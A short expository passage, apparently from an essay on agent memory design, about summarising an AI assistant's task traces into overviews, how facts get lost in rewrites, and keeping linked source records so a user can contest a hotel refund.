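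On day 240 a model would combine the task summaries into one overview, so a fact from day 12 would go through two rewrites instead of 33. If each rewrite kept a fact with probability 0.98, the fact would appear in the overview with probability 0.96. That is optimistic for the second rewrite, because no page-long overview can keep 98% of the facts from 720 tasks. But Ana could open the task summary beneath any line, and the trace beneath that, to find details missing from the overview.

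The dispute with the hotel shows when this is not enough. Ana paid €480 and got €390 back. A summary might say "cancelled the hotel and received a refund", which is true but leaves out the €90 she lost. A linked entry would show her both amounts. To argue for a full refund, she would need the cancellation terms shown when the assistant booked, the exact time it cancelled, and any reply from the hotel. She might also need proof that nobody had altered those records.

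If the provider has deleted the screenshot showing the terms, the summary may be the only record left, and the hotel has little reason to accept it. The harness should mark any summary sentence whose source has been deleted, so that Ana doesn't mistake it for one she can still check.
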